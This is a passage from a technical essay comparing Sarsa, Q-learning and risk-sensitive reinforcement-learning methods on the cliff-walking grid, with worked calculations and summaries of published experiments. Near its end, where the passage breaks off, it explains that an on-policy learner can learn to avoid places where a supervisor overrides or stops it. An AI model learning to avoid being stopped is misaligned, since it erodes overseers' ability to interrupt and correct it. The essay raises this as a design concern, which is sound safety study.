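How much exploration does it take before the edge route becomes the worse choice? Moving from the edge row to the middle row adds 2 steps. It also removes ten squares where the agent can fall with probability ε/4, at a cost of 100 points each time. If ε is small, so that two stray moves in a row are very rare, the detour saves about

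10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250ε

points per episode. This equals the 2 extra steps when ε = 0.008. Above that rate the middle row is better on average, and below it the edge is better.

The agent also loses its progress when it falls, which this calculation does not include. Compared with moving right, falling lowers the return by 102 points in the first edge square above the cliff and by 111 in the last, with an average of 106.5. Using this average instead of 100 lowers the break-even rate slightly, to 0.0075.

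The two routes are equally good when ε = 0.008, at which the agent takes a non-greedy move on only 0.6% of its steps, or about one in 167. Sutton and Barto's example uses ε = 0.1, more than twelve times this break-even rate.

If ε were gradually reduced, Sarsa could return to the edge once ε fell below the break-even rate of about 0.008. The edge would then be the best route even allowing for exploratory moves, but Sarsa would still have to visit it often enough to learn that the risk had shrunk.

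### How far from the edge?

The same reasoning can show whether it is worth going up to the top row. From the middle row, the agent falls only if it makes two bad moves: a stray move down to the edge row, and another one down from there. The probability is about (ε/4)² for each of the ten columns, so falls from the middle row cost around

10 × (ε/4)² × 100 = 62.5ε²

points per episode. At ε = 0.1 that is about 0.6 points. The top row would avoid nearly all of this, but it takes two more steps. The approximate costs of the three routes are:

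| ε | Edge row | Middle row | Top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 0.004 | 14 | 15.0 | 17 |
| 0.008 | 15 | 15.0 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 15.6 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 20.6 | 17 |

These figures leave out the risk at the start, which is the same for every route, and the chance of falling again after a fall. They also leave out harmless stray moves, which slightly affect the choice between the upper two rows. A stray move up from the top row only hits the wall, while one from the middle row adds a step back down later.

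By this count, the top row becomes the best route when 62.5ε² exceeds 2, or when ε is above about 0.18. Including harmless stray moves would lower this threshold somewhat. Jensen's ε of 0.3 is clearly above the threshold, while Sutton and Barto's 0.1 is below it.

Solving the full equations for ε = 0.1 gives an average return of about −21 for the middle row and −22 for the top row, so it is a little surprising that their Sarsa agent took the longer route along the top. If the step size shrank as Singh and colleagues' theorem requires, Sarsa should settle on the middle row, although the theorem strictly applies only when γ is below 1.

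With a constant step size, a difference of one point is too small to decide the route. A single fall can lower a value by 50 points, as in the example above, and the agent then avoids that move for a long time. Falls from the edge can affect the middle row in the same way. If the agent strays down from the middle row and then falls, Sarsa first lowers the value of the stray move, and later updates can pass some of the loss to the squares before it.

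Sarsa leaves the cliff edge because of the large gap between the edge and the upper rows. Which row it ends up on depends on details such as the step size, the length of training and chance.

### The general rule

The calculation works for other tasks in which a shorter route passes through places where a stray move does damage. To a first approximation, the detour is better on average if

extra cost of the detour < number of exposures × probability of a harmful slip × damage per slip.

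In the cliff example, the safer path loses 2 more points than the path along the edge. The edge path has 10 steps at which a random move could cause a fall, each with probability ε/4, and a fall loses 100 points. The two paths therefore break even when ε is about 0.008. If the cliff were half as long, the break-even rate would double to 0.016. If a fall lost 1,000 points, it would drop to about 0.0008. The narrow road beside the ditch had only one point per trip where a fall was possible.

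The rule compares only averages, so a fall counts for only the points the designer gave it, however bad it might be in reality. Danger also affects the choice only if it differs between routes. The start square in the cliff example is as dangerous as any square on the edge, but it doesn't affect the choice because the agent can't avoid it.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the general effect with a robot in a dangerous environment. Some of its exploratory actions will turn out badly, so an on-policy learner will tend to avoid the areas where exploring is more dangerous. It will do so only if avoiding them loses little enough reward.

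In a second small game, the preferred route also changes with ε. *Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021), a set of course slides from the University of British Columbia, describes a grid with six squares in two columns. The agent earns 10 points by moving left from the top-left square, which sends it back to the bottom-left square. The direct route goes up the left column, but the agent loses 100 points if it moves left from the middle square of that column and hits a wall. It can avoid this square by going up the right column. Unlike cliff walking, this game has no final goal, and later rewards count for less (γ = 0.9).

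*On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online textbook, gives learned values for the agent's first choice in the bottom-left square:

| Method | Up, past the dangerous wall | Right, around it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| Sarsa, 10% exploration | 13.95 | 13.04 |
| Sarsa, 20% exploration | 7.90 | 9.27 |

Q-learning gives the highest value to going up, whatever the exploration rate. Sarsa does too when it explores on 10% of its steps, but at 20% it gives the highest value to going right. UBC's slides report the same highest-valued moves for both methods at 20% after 40 million iterations, though the values in their tables are somewhat lower.

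The rule predicts this change quite well. Without exploration, the detour scores 23.28 − 19.48 = 3.8 points less than the direct way. The direct way has one dangerous square, where the agent draws "left" at random with probability ε/4 and loses 100 points, so the expected loss is about 25ε points. That is 2.5 points at 10% exploration, which is less than 3.8, and 5 points at 20%, which is more. The two losses are equal at about 15%.

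Sarsa's own values give almost the same answer. "Up" is ahead by 0.91 at 10% exploration and behind by 1.37 at 20%, so if the difference changes linearly, it reaches zero at about 14%.

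## Does the result hold when the cliff experiment is run with other settings?

The evidence in Sutton and Barto's book is quite limited. In the version of their graph in McGill University's (2026) lecture slides, both curves show smoothed results from a single run. One run can't show how far the result depends on luck, the step size, the penalty or the exploration rate. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different settings, and some averaged over many runs. Sarsa's detour is easy to reproduce, but its higher return depends on a suitable step size and on continued exploration.

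### Large step sizes

In 2009, van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues compared Sarsa, Expected Sarsa and Q-learning on the cliff grid for *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*. All three explored with ε = 0.1, and the step size α ranged from 0.1 to 1. In the second edition of their book, Sutton and Barto plot the average return for each step size over the first 100 episodes (from 50,000 runs) and over 100,000 episodes (from 10 runs).

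Expected Sarsa kept Sarsa's advantage over Q-learning and did better than Sarsa over a wide range of step sizes (α). Its long-run return was as good with α = 1 as with smaller values. Sarsa did well in the long run only with a small step size, with which it learned so slowly that its early return was poor.

Large step sizes hurt Sarsa because its update target depends on the next action, which is chosen partly at random. For example, with the optimal values in the table, the target for moving right from the edge square seven moves from the goal is −7 on 92.5% of visits, −9 on 5%, and −114 on the 2.5% when the next move is off the cliff. The target averages −9.775, with a standard deviation of 16.7.

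With a constant step size, the stored value never settles on the average, because each new target pulls it away again. If the other values stay fixed, its standard deviation is √(α/(2 − α)) times that of the targets. A smaller step size reduces these fluctuations, but the agent then needs more visits to correct a wrong initial value:

| Step size α | Standard deviation of the stored value | Visits needed to halve an initial error |
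|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 7 |
| 0.007 | 1.0 | 99 |

Moving up one row makes the trip 2 steps longer, which lowers the return by only 2 points. Even at α = 0.1, the noise in this one value is more than 2 points. A step size of 0.007 would reduce the noise to 1 point, but after 100 episodes the agent would have corrected only about half of its initial error.

Expected Sarsa doesn't face this trade-off on the cliff grid. It averages over the possible next moves, and each move has a fixed outcome, so its target in this example is −9.775 on every visit. With α = 1, it reaches that value in one update. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that Expected Sarsa's updates have zero variance in any deterministic environment. Q-learning's target doesn't depend on which next move is drawn either. If a wind sometimes blew the agent sideways, all three methods would have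 noisy targets and would need a smaller α.

At step sizes above about 0.9, Sarsa's long-run return was worse than its return over the first 100 episodes. Van Seijen and colleagues attribute this to divergence, in which the values in the table drift further and further from the correct ones.

The start square shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent selects "right", falls off the cliff, returns to the start and selects "right" again. Sarsa's target is then −100 plus the stored value of "right" in the start square. With α = 1, that value drops by 100, and by another 100 each time this recurs. The low value can then spread to other squares through their updates. The agent also avoids actions whose values are too low, so it rarely corrects them. Expected Sarsa gives the value of the second "right" a weight of only 0.025, however often the agent selects it.

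### Higher exploration rates

Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, ran the same task for 2,000 episodes and averaged over 200 runs. They used ε = 0.1 for Sarsa and Q-learning, and both 0.1 and 0.5 for Expected Sarsa. They also tested their own method, Blackwell Q-learning, which has no ε. It chooses among the actions whose values are above the average value of its current policy, with probabilities proportional to how far above they are. Its update target averages over its policy, as Expected Sarsa's does.

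Blackwell Q-learning and Expected Sarsa with ε = 0.1 finished with the best returns, and Expected Sarsa reached them sooner. Expected Sarsa with ε = 0.5 did worse than Sarsa with ε = 0.1. Li and colleagues conclude that Expected Sarsa's success depends on a carefully chosen exploration rate.

A rough calculation suggests that no route could have given the agent a good return with ε = 0.5. It makes each non-greedy move with probability 0.125, so it takes about twice as many steps as the route requires, or about 34 for the 17-move route along the top. It also falls from the start square about once every five episodes, which lowers its average return by 20 points. The total is about −54, before counting falls from other squares. Q-learning gets about the same return walking along the edge with ε = 0.1.

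Jensen used ε = 0.3 and gave the agent +50 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling. Either event ends the episode, so an agent that falls misses the goal reward instead of returning to the start. The start and the goal are nine columns apart. If the cliff fills the eight squares between them, the edge and the middle row are equally good at about ε = 0.007, close to the 0.008 on Sutton and Barto's grid. At ε = 0.3, an agent on the edge route crosses safely with probability 0.925⁹, or about 50%. Jensen still found the usual contrast between Sarsa and Q-learning.

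*Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roibu, 2019), a student dissertation at the University of Sheffield, reports the same contrast with a goal reward of +10, a penalty of −100 and γ = 0.9. Over 10,000 episodes, the Q-learning agent learned the path along the edge, while the Sarsa agent learned a longer path and collected more reward during training.

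Roibu also tested both methods in a small maze with a trap. Each step gave a reward of −0.1, the trap −1 and the goal +1. Both agents learned the same path, which was both the shortest and the safest.

### An off-policy method that avoids the cliff

All the agents that avoided the edge in these experiments learned the value of a policy that still explored. An off-policy method can also avoid the edge if its target policy is random enough, as Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) showed with their G-learning method in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*.

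They designed it to correct a different fault in Q-learning. Early in training, the values in the table are noisy, and the highest of several is likely to be too high by chance. Q-learning uses that value in its update target, so its estimates tend to be too high at first. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

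G-learning replaces the maximum with a softer quantity. Fox and colleagues write it in terms of costs, but in terms of rewards the future term is

(1/β) log Σ_a ρ(a|S′) e^{βG(S′, a)}.

Here G(S′, a) is the value in the table, and ρ is a simple random policy that the designer chooses in advance. In their experiments, ρ gives every action the same probability. The number β controls how far the target policy may depart from ρ. For a state with two actions worth 10 and 2, the future term depends on β as follows:

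| β | Future term |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 9.9 |
| very large | 10 |

When β is near 0, the future term is the plain average, which is the value of choosing at random. When β is very large, the future term is the maximum, and G-learning becomes Q-learning. In between, the target policy favours better actions, but its value is reduced by a penalty for departing from random behaviour. At β = 1, the policy almost always takes the better action, and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.7 points. Fox and colleagues increase β steadily during training, so the target policy starts out random and becomes greedier as the estimates improve.

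"Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates" compares G-learning, Q-learning and Expected Sarsa on a version of cliff walking where the penalty is 1 for each step and only 5 for a fall. The comparison covered 250,000 steps in 100 runs, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Q-learning soon walked along the edge and sometimes fell. Expected Sarsa quickly learned to avoid the cliff, and G-learning avoided it even better.

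Expected Sarsa's detour is less clearly worthwhile here than with a penalty of 100. If the cliff is as long as Sutton and Barto's, the detour gives a higher return only when ε is above about 0.06, which is not far below the 0.1 they used. More than half of the reward lost in a fall then comes from having to start again, rather than from the penalty.

G-learning avoids the cliff because its target policy is at first much more random than the agent's behaviour. Near the edge, a random walker soon falls, and a policy that reliably avoids "down" is penalised for departing from random behaviour. Far from the cliff, random moves only waste a few steps, so the longer route has the higher value as long as β is small. The agent chooses its moves ε-greedily from these values, so it stays away from the edge.

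This caution should be temporary. As β grows, the values approach those of Q-learning and the edge becomes the preferred route again, whereas under Sarsa with a fixed ε the detour remains preferable. By the schedule that Fox and colleagues give, β had reached only 0.25 by the end of the cliff runs. At that point, if two actions differed in value by 5, the target policy would choose the better one only about 3.5 times as often as the other, which is far from greedy.

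Fox and colleagues also report that G-learning's values approached the optimal ones faster than those of the other two methods, which is a little surprising with β still so low. The comparison isn't quite fair to Expected Sarsa, because with a fixed ε its values converge to those of an exploring agent rather than the optimal ones.

### Reducing exploration during training

Fox and colleagues note that designers can lower ε after the learning phase. Q-learning's agent then keeps its route but falls less often. On Sutton and Barto's grid, its average return would rise from about −50 at ε = 0.1 to about −16 at ε = 0.01. If Sarsa's agent kept to the top row, Q-learning would overtake it in training return when ε fell to about 0.015.

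Sarsa could take an extremely long time to return to the edge. Suppose ε has fallen to 0.008 while the agent walks along the middle row, and its values still favour "up" in the edge row. Each non-greedy move then has a probability of 0.002. To learn whether moving right from a particular edge square has become worthwhile, the agent must stray down into that square and then stray right, which happens about once in 250,000 episodes. The agent passes through the square above the start in every episode, but even there it tries "right" only about once in 500 episodes.

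An agent that explores very little from the start can avoid this problem. All rewards on this grid are negative, so if the table starts with zeros, untried moves look better than those the agent has tried. Even an almost greedy agent will then test the edge early on, before it learns to stay away.

The schedule also has to bring ε low enough for the edge to become the better route. Roibu reduced ε during training, but only from 0.5 to about 0.25 over the 10,000 episodes. On that schedule, ε would have taken about 615,000 episodes to reach 0.008. Setting ε to 1/k in episode k would reach that level after 125 episodes, and 1/√k would take about 15,600. Two experiments that both use "decaying exploration" can therefore produce different routes if one stops before ε is low enough.

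### Testing the learned policies without exploration

Without exploration, Q-learning scores −13, while Sarsa scores −17 on the top row or −15 on the middle row. This reverses the ranking from training and narrows the gap from about 25 points to between 2 and 4.

These figures assume that each table contains a complete route to the goal. With a large step size, Sarsa's table may not contain one, because a recent fall can leave one value so low that the greedy move in each of two neighbouring squares leads to the other. During training the agent would escape, because each step back and forth lowers the values of those moves, but in a test with learning switched off it would walk between the two squares forever.

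Fox and colleagues measured the quality of the greedy policy on their other grids, but on the cliff they measured the policy that was still exploring. This choice matters because staying away from the edge improves the exploring policy's score, but the same detour would lower the greedy policy's score.

A designer who cares about reward both during and after training can add the two. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning earned about 25 points less per episode than Sarsa during training, or about 12,500 points less over 500 episodes. If both agents then stopped exploring, Q-learning would earn 4 points more per episode than Sarsa on its top-row route, so it would need more than 3,000 episodes to make up for its falls during training.

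The reruns support Sutton and Barto's result for the return during training, while the agent keeps exploring. All of them used an ε of at least 0.1, so they don't test the low exploration rates at which the route along the edge should become better for both methods. They also don't show that Sarsa finds a better policy than Q-learning for an agent that has stopped exploring.

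## Is Sarsa cautious, or does it only allow for its own mistakes?

Sarsa only allows for its own mistakes. In the cliff experiments it kept away from the edge because its exploratory moves made the route along the edge worse on average. A cautious agent would also give up some average reward to avoid a rare disaster, but neither Sarsa's update nor Q-learning's has a term for that trade-off.

### A risk that Sarsa takes

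Suppose an agent can choose between a detour that always loses 4 points and a direct route that loses nothing on 99% of trips and 300 points on the other 1%. The direct route loses 3 points on average, so Sarsa learns a value of −3 for it and −4 for the detour, and takes the direct route. It would switch only if the chance of the 300-point loss rose above 4 in 300, or about 1.3%. Over 100 trips, the agent would lose 400 points on the detour and an average of 300 on the direct route, but the direct route has a 63% chance of at least one 300-point loss and a 26% chance of two or more.

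García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call maximising the expected return a risk-neutral criterion because it ignores the variance. Their contrasting example is a firm that makes conservative decisions to avoid bankruptcy, even though this probably lowers its expected profits.

The cliff grid contains the same kind of gamble. At ε = 0.004, half the break-even rate, an agent on the edge row falls in about 1% of episodes, and Sarsa's values should still favour the edge. Sarsa's apparent caution fades as ε decreases because it is only a correction for the agent's own random moves.

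A designer can make Sarsa more careful by raising the penalty. If the loss in the first example were 500 points instead of 300, the direct route would lose 5 points on average and Sarsa would take the detour. This doesn't work for Q-learning on the cliff grid, because the penalty doesn't affect the value of the greedy route. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also object that punishing large losses more heavily than small ones requires a lot of prior knowledge.

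A larger penalty can't produce every kind of caution either. An agent that can withstand one loss of 300 points but not two would have to choose differently after the first, so its state would have to include its past losses. This makes the table of action values larger, and it isn't always clear what to add to the state.

### The agent's noise and the environment's noise

Stray moves can come from the agent or from the environment, and Sarsa and Q-learning treat only the agent's own stray moves differently. Suppose the agent always picks its best move, but on the edge row a gust of wind blows it off the cliff on 2.5% of its steps. Q-learning updates the chosen move with whatever happened next, so its values average over the gusts. In the edge square six moves from the goal, and with the other values unchanged, "right" is now worth

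0.975 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−113) = −8.675.

This is 2.675 lower than without wind, the same amount by which the cliff lowered Sarsa's average in that square. Over all ten edge squares, the gusts reduce the total reward by about 27 points and the detour reduces it by 2, so Q-learning leaves the edge too.

Q-learning on a slippery grid, where the environment replaces 10% of the chosen moves with random ones, exactly matches Sarsa with ε = 0.1 on the ordinary grid. Random moves are equally likely in both cases, so the best achievable return from each square is the same. Q-learning should therefore learn the route that Sarsa converges to, which in theory is the middle row.

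In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) included this slippery grid in their experiments and added exploration with ε = 0.1. The agent moves at random if it explores or slips, which happens on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of steps. Sarsa's values allow for the full 19%, while Q-learning's allow only for the 10% chance of slipping. By the earlier rough count, the middle and top rows differ by less than a point at 19%, so the remaining disagreement should hardly matter.

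Bloch (2011), in *Temporal Second Difference Traces*, tested Q-learning on a cliff grid where the environment turned 20% of moves by 90 degrees, half to each side, so a step along the edge had a 10% chance of going over. After 5,000 episodes, Q-learning had the best policy of the four off-policy methods compared. Bloch measured how much reward each policy lost relative to the best possible policy but did not plot the routes, so Q-learning's detour away from the edge is an inference from the theory.

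The distinction matters because a designer can switch off exploration after training but can't switch off the wind. Without exploration, an agent on the ordinary grid no longer needs the detour, while an agent on the slippery grid still does, whichever method it used to learn.

Sometimes the agent's noise can't be switched off either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment in which the agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 point per step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5 points, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9. It then makes the greedy move with probability 0.325 and each of the others with probability 0.225, so in open space it takes about ten steps to get one square closer to the coin.

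Q-learning values the position after the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so the 5 points look like a pure gain. Sarsa's values account for the stumbling, so it learns that drinking leads to a poor return. The agent needs to allow for its own mistakes here because they are a lasting result of drinking. But Sarsa would still drink if the whisky gave more points than the stumbling lost on average.

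### Learning from the worst outcome

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. Several of the first kind need only a small change to the Q-learning update.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and proposed judging each action by its worst possible outcome instead. His counterpart to Q-learning uses the update

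Q̂(S, A) ← min{Q̂(S, A), R + γ max_a Q̂(S′, a)}.

The stored value drops whenever an outcome is worse than any before it, and it never rises. The method has no step size because it doesn't average outcomes. The table has to start with values that are too high, since the update can't raise one that is too low.

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies. Apart from a later reward that is the same for both, one policy averages 311 points but can yield as little as 44, while the other always yields 310. A risk-neutral agent chooses the first policy because its average is 1 point higher, and a worst-case agent chooses the second. In the example with the detour, once the loss has occurred, Heger's method values the direct route at −300 and takes the detour, and it would do so even if the chance of the loss were one in a billion.

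On the ordinary cliff grid, however, Heger's method learns the path along the edge. Its update uses the worst outcome the environment could produce but still assumes the best next action, so it ignores the agent's own stray moves. Every move on that grid has only one outcome, so the result is the same as Q-learning's.

This pessimism can badly hurt performance if the environment is noisy. On the slippery grid, a long enough run of bad luck can carry the agent into the cliff repeatedly from any square, so no route has a good worst case. García and Fernández report that Chris Gaskett tested the method with greedy action selection in a noisy cliff world in 2003. His agent never reached the goal, and he found that the method's pessimism could do more harm than good.

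Heger also proposed a milder criterion that ignores very bad returns if their total probability is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the agent would ignore the 1% chance of losing 300 points and take the direct route, but with a limit of 0.5% it would take the detour. Because the route depends on the limit, the designer needs some idea of how likely the disasters are.

### Giving more weight to bad surprises

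Neuneier and Mihatsch looked for something between the average and the worst case. Their method first computes the usual Q-learning correction,

δ = R + γ max_a Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A),

and then scales it according to its sign:

- if δ is positive, Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α(1 − c)δ
- if δ is negative, Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α(1 + c)δ

The designer chooses c between −1 and 1. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. With a positive c, outcomes worse than the current estimate move it further than better ones do. A negative c makes the agent risk-seeking.

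The value settles where the weighted corrections cancel out. For the direct route, with its 1% chance of losing 300 points, this gives

Q = −3(1 + c)/(1 − 0.98c).

Dividing this value by −300 gives the probability of loss at which a risk-neutral agent would value the route equally:

| c | Value of the direct route | Equivalent probability of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | −4.5 | 1.5% |
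| 0.5 | −8.8 | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | −48 | 16% |
| 0.99 | −200 | 67% |

Taking the detour always loses 4 points, so its value doesn't depend on c. The agent prefers it when c is above about 0.14. As c approaches 1, the value of the direct route approaches Heger's −300.

Neuneier and Mihatsch report that the method converges under the usual conditions when values are stored in a table, but more slowly as c approaches 1 or −1. A larger step size partly offsets this. According to García and Fernández, a longer 2002 study by the same two researchers showed that the method behaves in the limit like an older approach that applies an exponential function to the whole return.

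Neuneier and Mihatsch tested it on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but was more likely to drop suddenly the higher it went. The agent chose between holding the stock and holding cash, and paid a fee for moving into the stock. With c = 0.3, the agent became more reluctant to buy, but its choices when it already held the stock stayed the same. With c = 0.8, it also sold more readily. With c = 0.9, it chose the stock in only five of the possible situations. Under the worst-case policy, it never invested, because the price could always fall.

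They then started 10,000 simulated runs from a price at which a drop was likely, with c set to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values of c led to fewer losses but made no significant difference to the gains. This is an advantage over methods that penalise variance, which also penalise unusually good results.

An agent trained with this update also walks along the edge of the ordinary cliff grid, because once the values are right, every correction on that grid is 0 and scaling it changes nothing. Applying the same weights to Sarsa's corrections would produce an agent that both allows for its own mistakes and is averse to them. For example, in the edge square seven moves from the goal, Sarsa's average target for "right" was −9.775. With c = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the stored value would settle at about −14.7.

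### Allowing for the worst action

Gaskett's own method, β-pessimistic Q-learning, assumes that the agent will sometimes take the worst action available. García and Fernández give its update as a mixture of the highest and lowest values in the next state:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ((1 − β) max_a Q(S′, a) + β min_a Q(S′, a)) − Q(S, A)]

This β is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the β in G-learning. With β = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning. If the next state has two actions worth 10 and 2, the future term is 10 − 8β, so β = 0.05 gives 9.6, the same as Expected Sarsa with ε = 0.1. On the cliff grid, at the edge square six moves from the goal, the best action is worth −6 and the worst is worth −113. There, β = 0.025 gives a future term of −8.675, close to Expected Sarsa's −8.775, but β = 0.5 gives −59.5.

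In Gaskett's tests, β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as Heger's method, although the agent sometimes reached the goal. This pessimism is unsurprising, because an agent that chooses the worst move on every second step makes no progress on average.

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) used this kind of pessimism to model anxious avoidance in people.

Klima and colleagues generalised the idea with what they call the κ-operator. They assume that several controllers could take charge of the agent, each with a known probability. One is the agent's own policy, and the others might be an attacker or a fault. The value of a state is then the average over all of them:

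V(s) = Σ_σ p(σ|s) Σ_a σ(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here p(σ|s) is the probability that controller σ is in charge in state s, and σ(a|s) is the probability that it then takes action a. If the only other controller is an attacker that always takes the lowest-valued action and is in charge with probability κ, the formula gives Gaskett's mixture with β = κ. Klima and colleagues call this version Q(κ). They also define an on-policy version, Expected Sarsa(κ), which replaces the maximum with the average over the agent's ε-greedy policy.

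Suppose, in the operator, that the agent's own policy is greedy and that with probability ε a fault takes control and picks a random action. The state value then equals the future term of on-policy Expected Sarsa. Sarsa's apparent caution therefore prepares the agent for one particular fault, random moves at the rate at which it explored, and the agent would stay prepared for that fault after exploration stopped. An attacker that took control equally often would be more dangerous, because on the edge it could always move down, while a random move goes down only a quarter of the time.

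Klima and colleagues prove that both of their methods converge to a unique set of values when κ is fixed, provided that ε is also fixed in the on-policy method. If κ decreases to zero, the values converge to the optimal ones, provided that exploration also decreases suitably in the on-policy method. They leave open whether Expected Sarsa(κ) converges when κ stays fixed and ε decreases.

Their cliff experiments repeated those of van Seijen and colleagues in three settings: the ordinary grid, the slippery grid, and a grid where an attacker chose 10% of the moves. With ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, their two methods had the best average return over the first 100 episodes, especially under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, the two methods beat Sarsa and Q-learning and did at least as well as Expected Sarsa.

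In a second test, Klima and colleagues trained all the methods without attacks, then attacked them on 0.1% to 20% of steps, with κ set to the true rate. On the cliff grid, the new methods did only about as well as Sarsa or Expected Sarsa over part of this range. They explain that the grid has few safe routes.

The methods differed more clearly on a larger grid with puddles. Two agents steered one robot, one vertically and the other horizontally, and stepping into a puddle lost them 100 points and sent the robot back to the start. Q(κ) did best at every attack rate. Even when κ was 0.001, it found a route that was as short as Q-learning's but kept further from the puddles. Q-learning rates equally short routes the same, so a very small amount of pessimism is enough to favor the one with more room for error.

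These methods need an estimate of how often the agent will lose control, but the estimate can be rough. With the estimate, κ, fixed at 0.1 and the true attack rate varying around it, they still beat the standard methods in most cases. On the cliff grid Sarsa did about as well, though its results varied widely between runs.

### What each method guards against

This table applies these updates to two of the examples. The first column of numbers gives the future term for the edge square six moves from the goal on the ordinary grid, where all the noise comes from the agent. The second gives the value of the direct route with a 1% chance of losing 300 points, assuming the chance comes from the environment and the loss ends the trip.

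| Method | Edge square | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −6 | −3 |
| Expected Sarsa, ε = 0.1 | −8.8 | −3 |
| Heger's worst-case method | −6 | −300 |
| Neuneier and Mihatsch's method, c = 0.5 | −6 | −8.8 |
| Q(κ), κ = 0.1 | −16.7 | −3 |
| Expected Sarsa(κ), κ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | −19.2 | −3 |

None of the methods lowers both numbers. The methods of Heger and of Neuneier and Mihatsch guard against bad luck in the environment, while Expected Sarsa and the κ methods guard against bad actions. A κ method averages over controllers, so it is still risk-neutral about everything its assumptions include. A designer who worries about both bad luck and bad actions would have to combine the two kinds of method, as the weighted version of Sarsa above does.

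All the methods that use the environment's probabilities learn them from experience, and that experience may understate how common a rare loss is. Robust methods therefore consider a set of possible models of the environment and maximise the average return under the least favourable one. If the chance of losing 300 points could be anywhere between 0.5% and 2%, such a method would assume 2%, value the direct route at −6 and take the detour. *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) presents a Q-learning algorithm that uses a finite set of models, whereas earlier robust algorithms considered all the models within a certain distance of a reference model. The designer still has to decide which models to include, and if the set is too large, the agent is again planning for the worst case.

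Too much pessimism hurts the agent in every version. On the ordinary cliff grid, Q(κ) with κ = 0.1 should choose the top row, because the middle row would lose it an average of about 10 points per trip to two worst moves in a row, while the top row would lose it only about 1 point to three in a row. If no attack ever comes, the agent wastes 4 steps on every trip. In harsher settings, it may never reach the goal or buy the stock. García and Fernández add that the distorted values no longer show the actions' true long-run worth.

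Pessimism can also keep an agent from discovering that its value estimates are too low. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues note in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that pessimistic updates reduce exploration. The updates they discuss correct estimation errors in neural networks rather than guard against danger, but the mechanism is the same. An agent that undervalues an action rarely tries it, so it collects little evidence that could raise the estimate.

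### Before the first fall

None of these updates protects the agent from its first accident, because even a worst-case method can only use outcomes that have already occurred. In the example with the detour, suppose the table starts with zeros and the agent acts greedily with Heger's method. One trip on the detour lowers the detour's value to −4, while the direct route's value stays at 0 until something goes wrong. The agent then takes the direct route every time until it has an accident and loses 300 points, which takes 100 trips on average.

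On the cliff grid, a table stores a separate value for each of the 11 moves that lead into the cliff, so a fall from one square does not directly lower the values of the other ten. Starting all values at zero makes this worse, because an untried step off the cliff then has a higher value than the moves the agent has tried. With α = 0.1, the first fall lowers that move's value only from 0 to −10, about as low as the true values of some safe moves, so the agent may well step off again.

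Sarsa needs more falls to learn its detour, because a fall can lower the value of a move along the edge only if it comes after that move. The convergence theorems for both methods assume that the agent never stops trying steps off the cliff.

As Klima and colleagues say, their agents can learn to withstand attacks without observing any. But the minimum in their update reflects the danger of the cliff only once the value table contains a low value for stepping off it. In their experiments, the agents could learn that value by falling during exploration.

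The agent on the cliff grid starts again after a fall, but a helicopter that crashes while learning to hover can't. García and Fernández argue that an agent in a high-risk environment can't avoid every dangerous state without some outside knowledge, because an agent exploring at random has to visit such a state before it can recognise the danger. Methods that estimate the probability of an accident in order to keep it below a limit, such as the one in Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, also need repeated accidents if they learn that probability by trial and error.

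The methods in the second half of García and Fernández's classification mostly supply this knowledge. A designer can fill the table with sensible initial values, derive a first policy from demonstrations, or have a teacher advise the agent or override its actions. The winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition, for example, started its search from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. Another approach lets the agent visit only states from which it can probably get back, but it also needs a model to predict which states those are. A later survey by Gu, Yang and colleagues, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describes research on safe learning algorithms as being in its early stages.

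Leike and colleagues included this problem in their test environments. A robot has to cross an island to reach a goal, and it breaks if it enters the water. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero from the first episode. It can do this only because the designers already knew that water was dangerous and gave the robot a sensor for it.

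## What does each method learn when a supervisor or a fault changes its actions?

A supervisor who overrides a dangerous action can prevent the agent's first accident, but the override can also affect what the agent learns. Sarsa's values include the effects of disturbances along a route, so a Sarsa agent can learn to avoid places where people stop it, just as it learns to avoid the cliff edge. Q-learning can learn as if nobody had intervened. Accounting for disturbances is useful near a cliff, but when the disturbance is a person pressing a stop button, the designer usually wants the agent to stop without learning to avoid being stopped.

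An action modification occurs when the action carried out differs from the one the agent's policy chose. An override is one kind, but faults can also modify actions. For example, a robot with a damaged motor may choose to turn left but go straight instead.

### A robot in the rain

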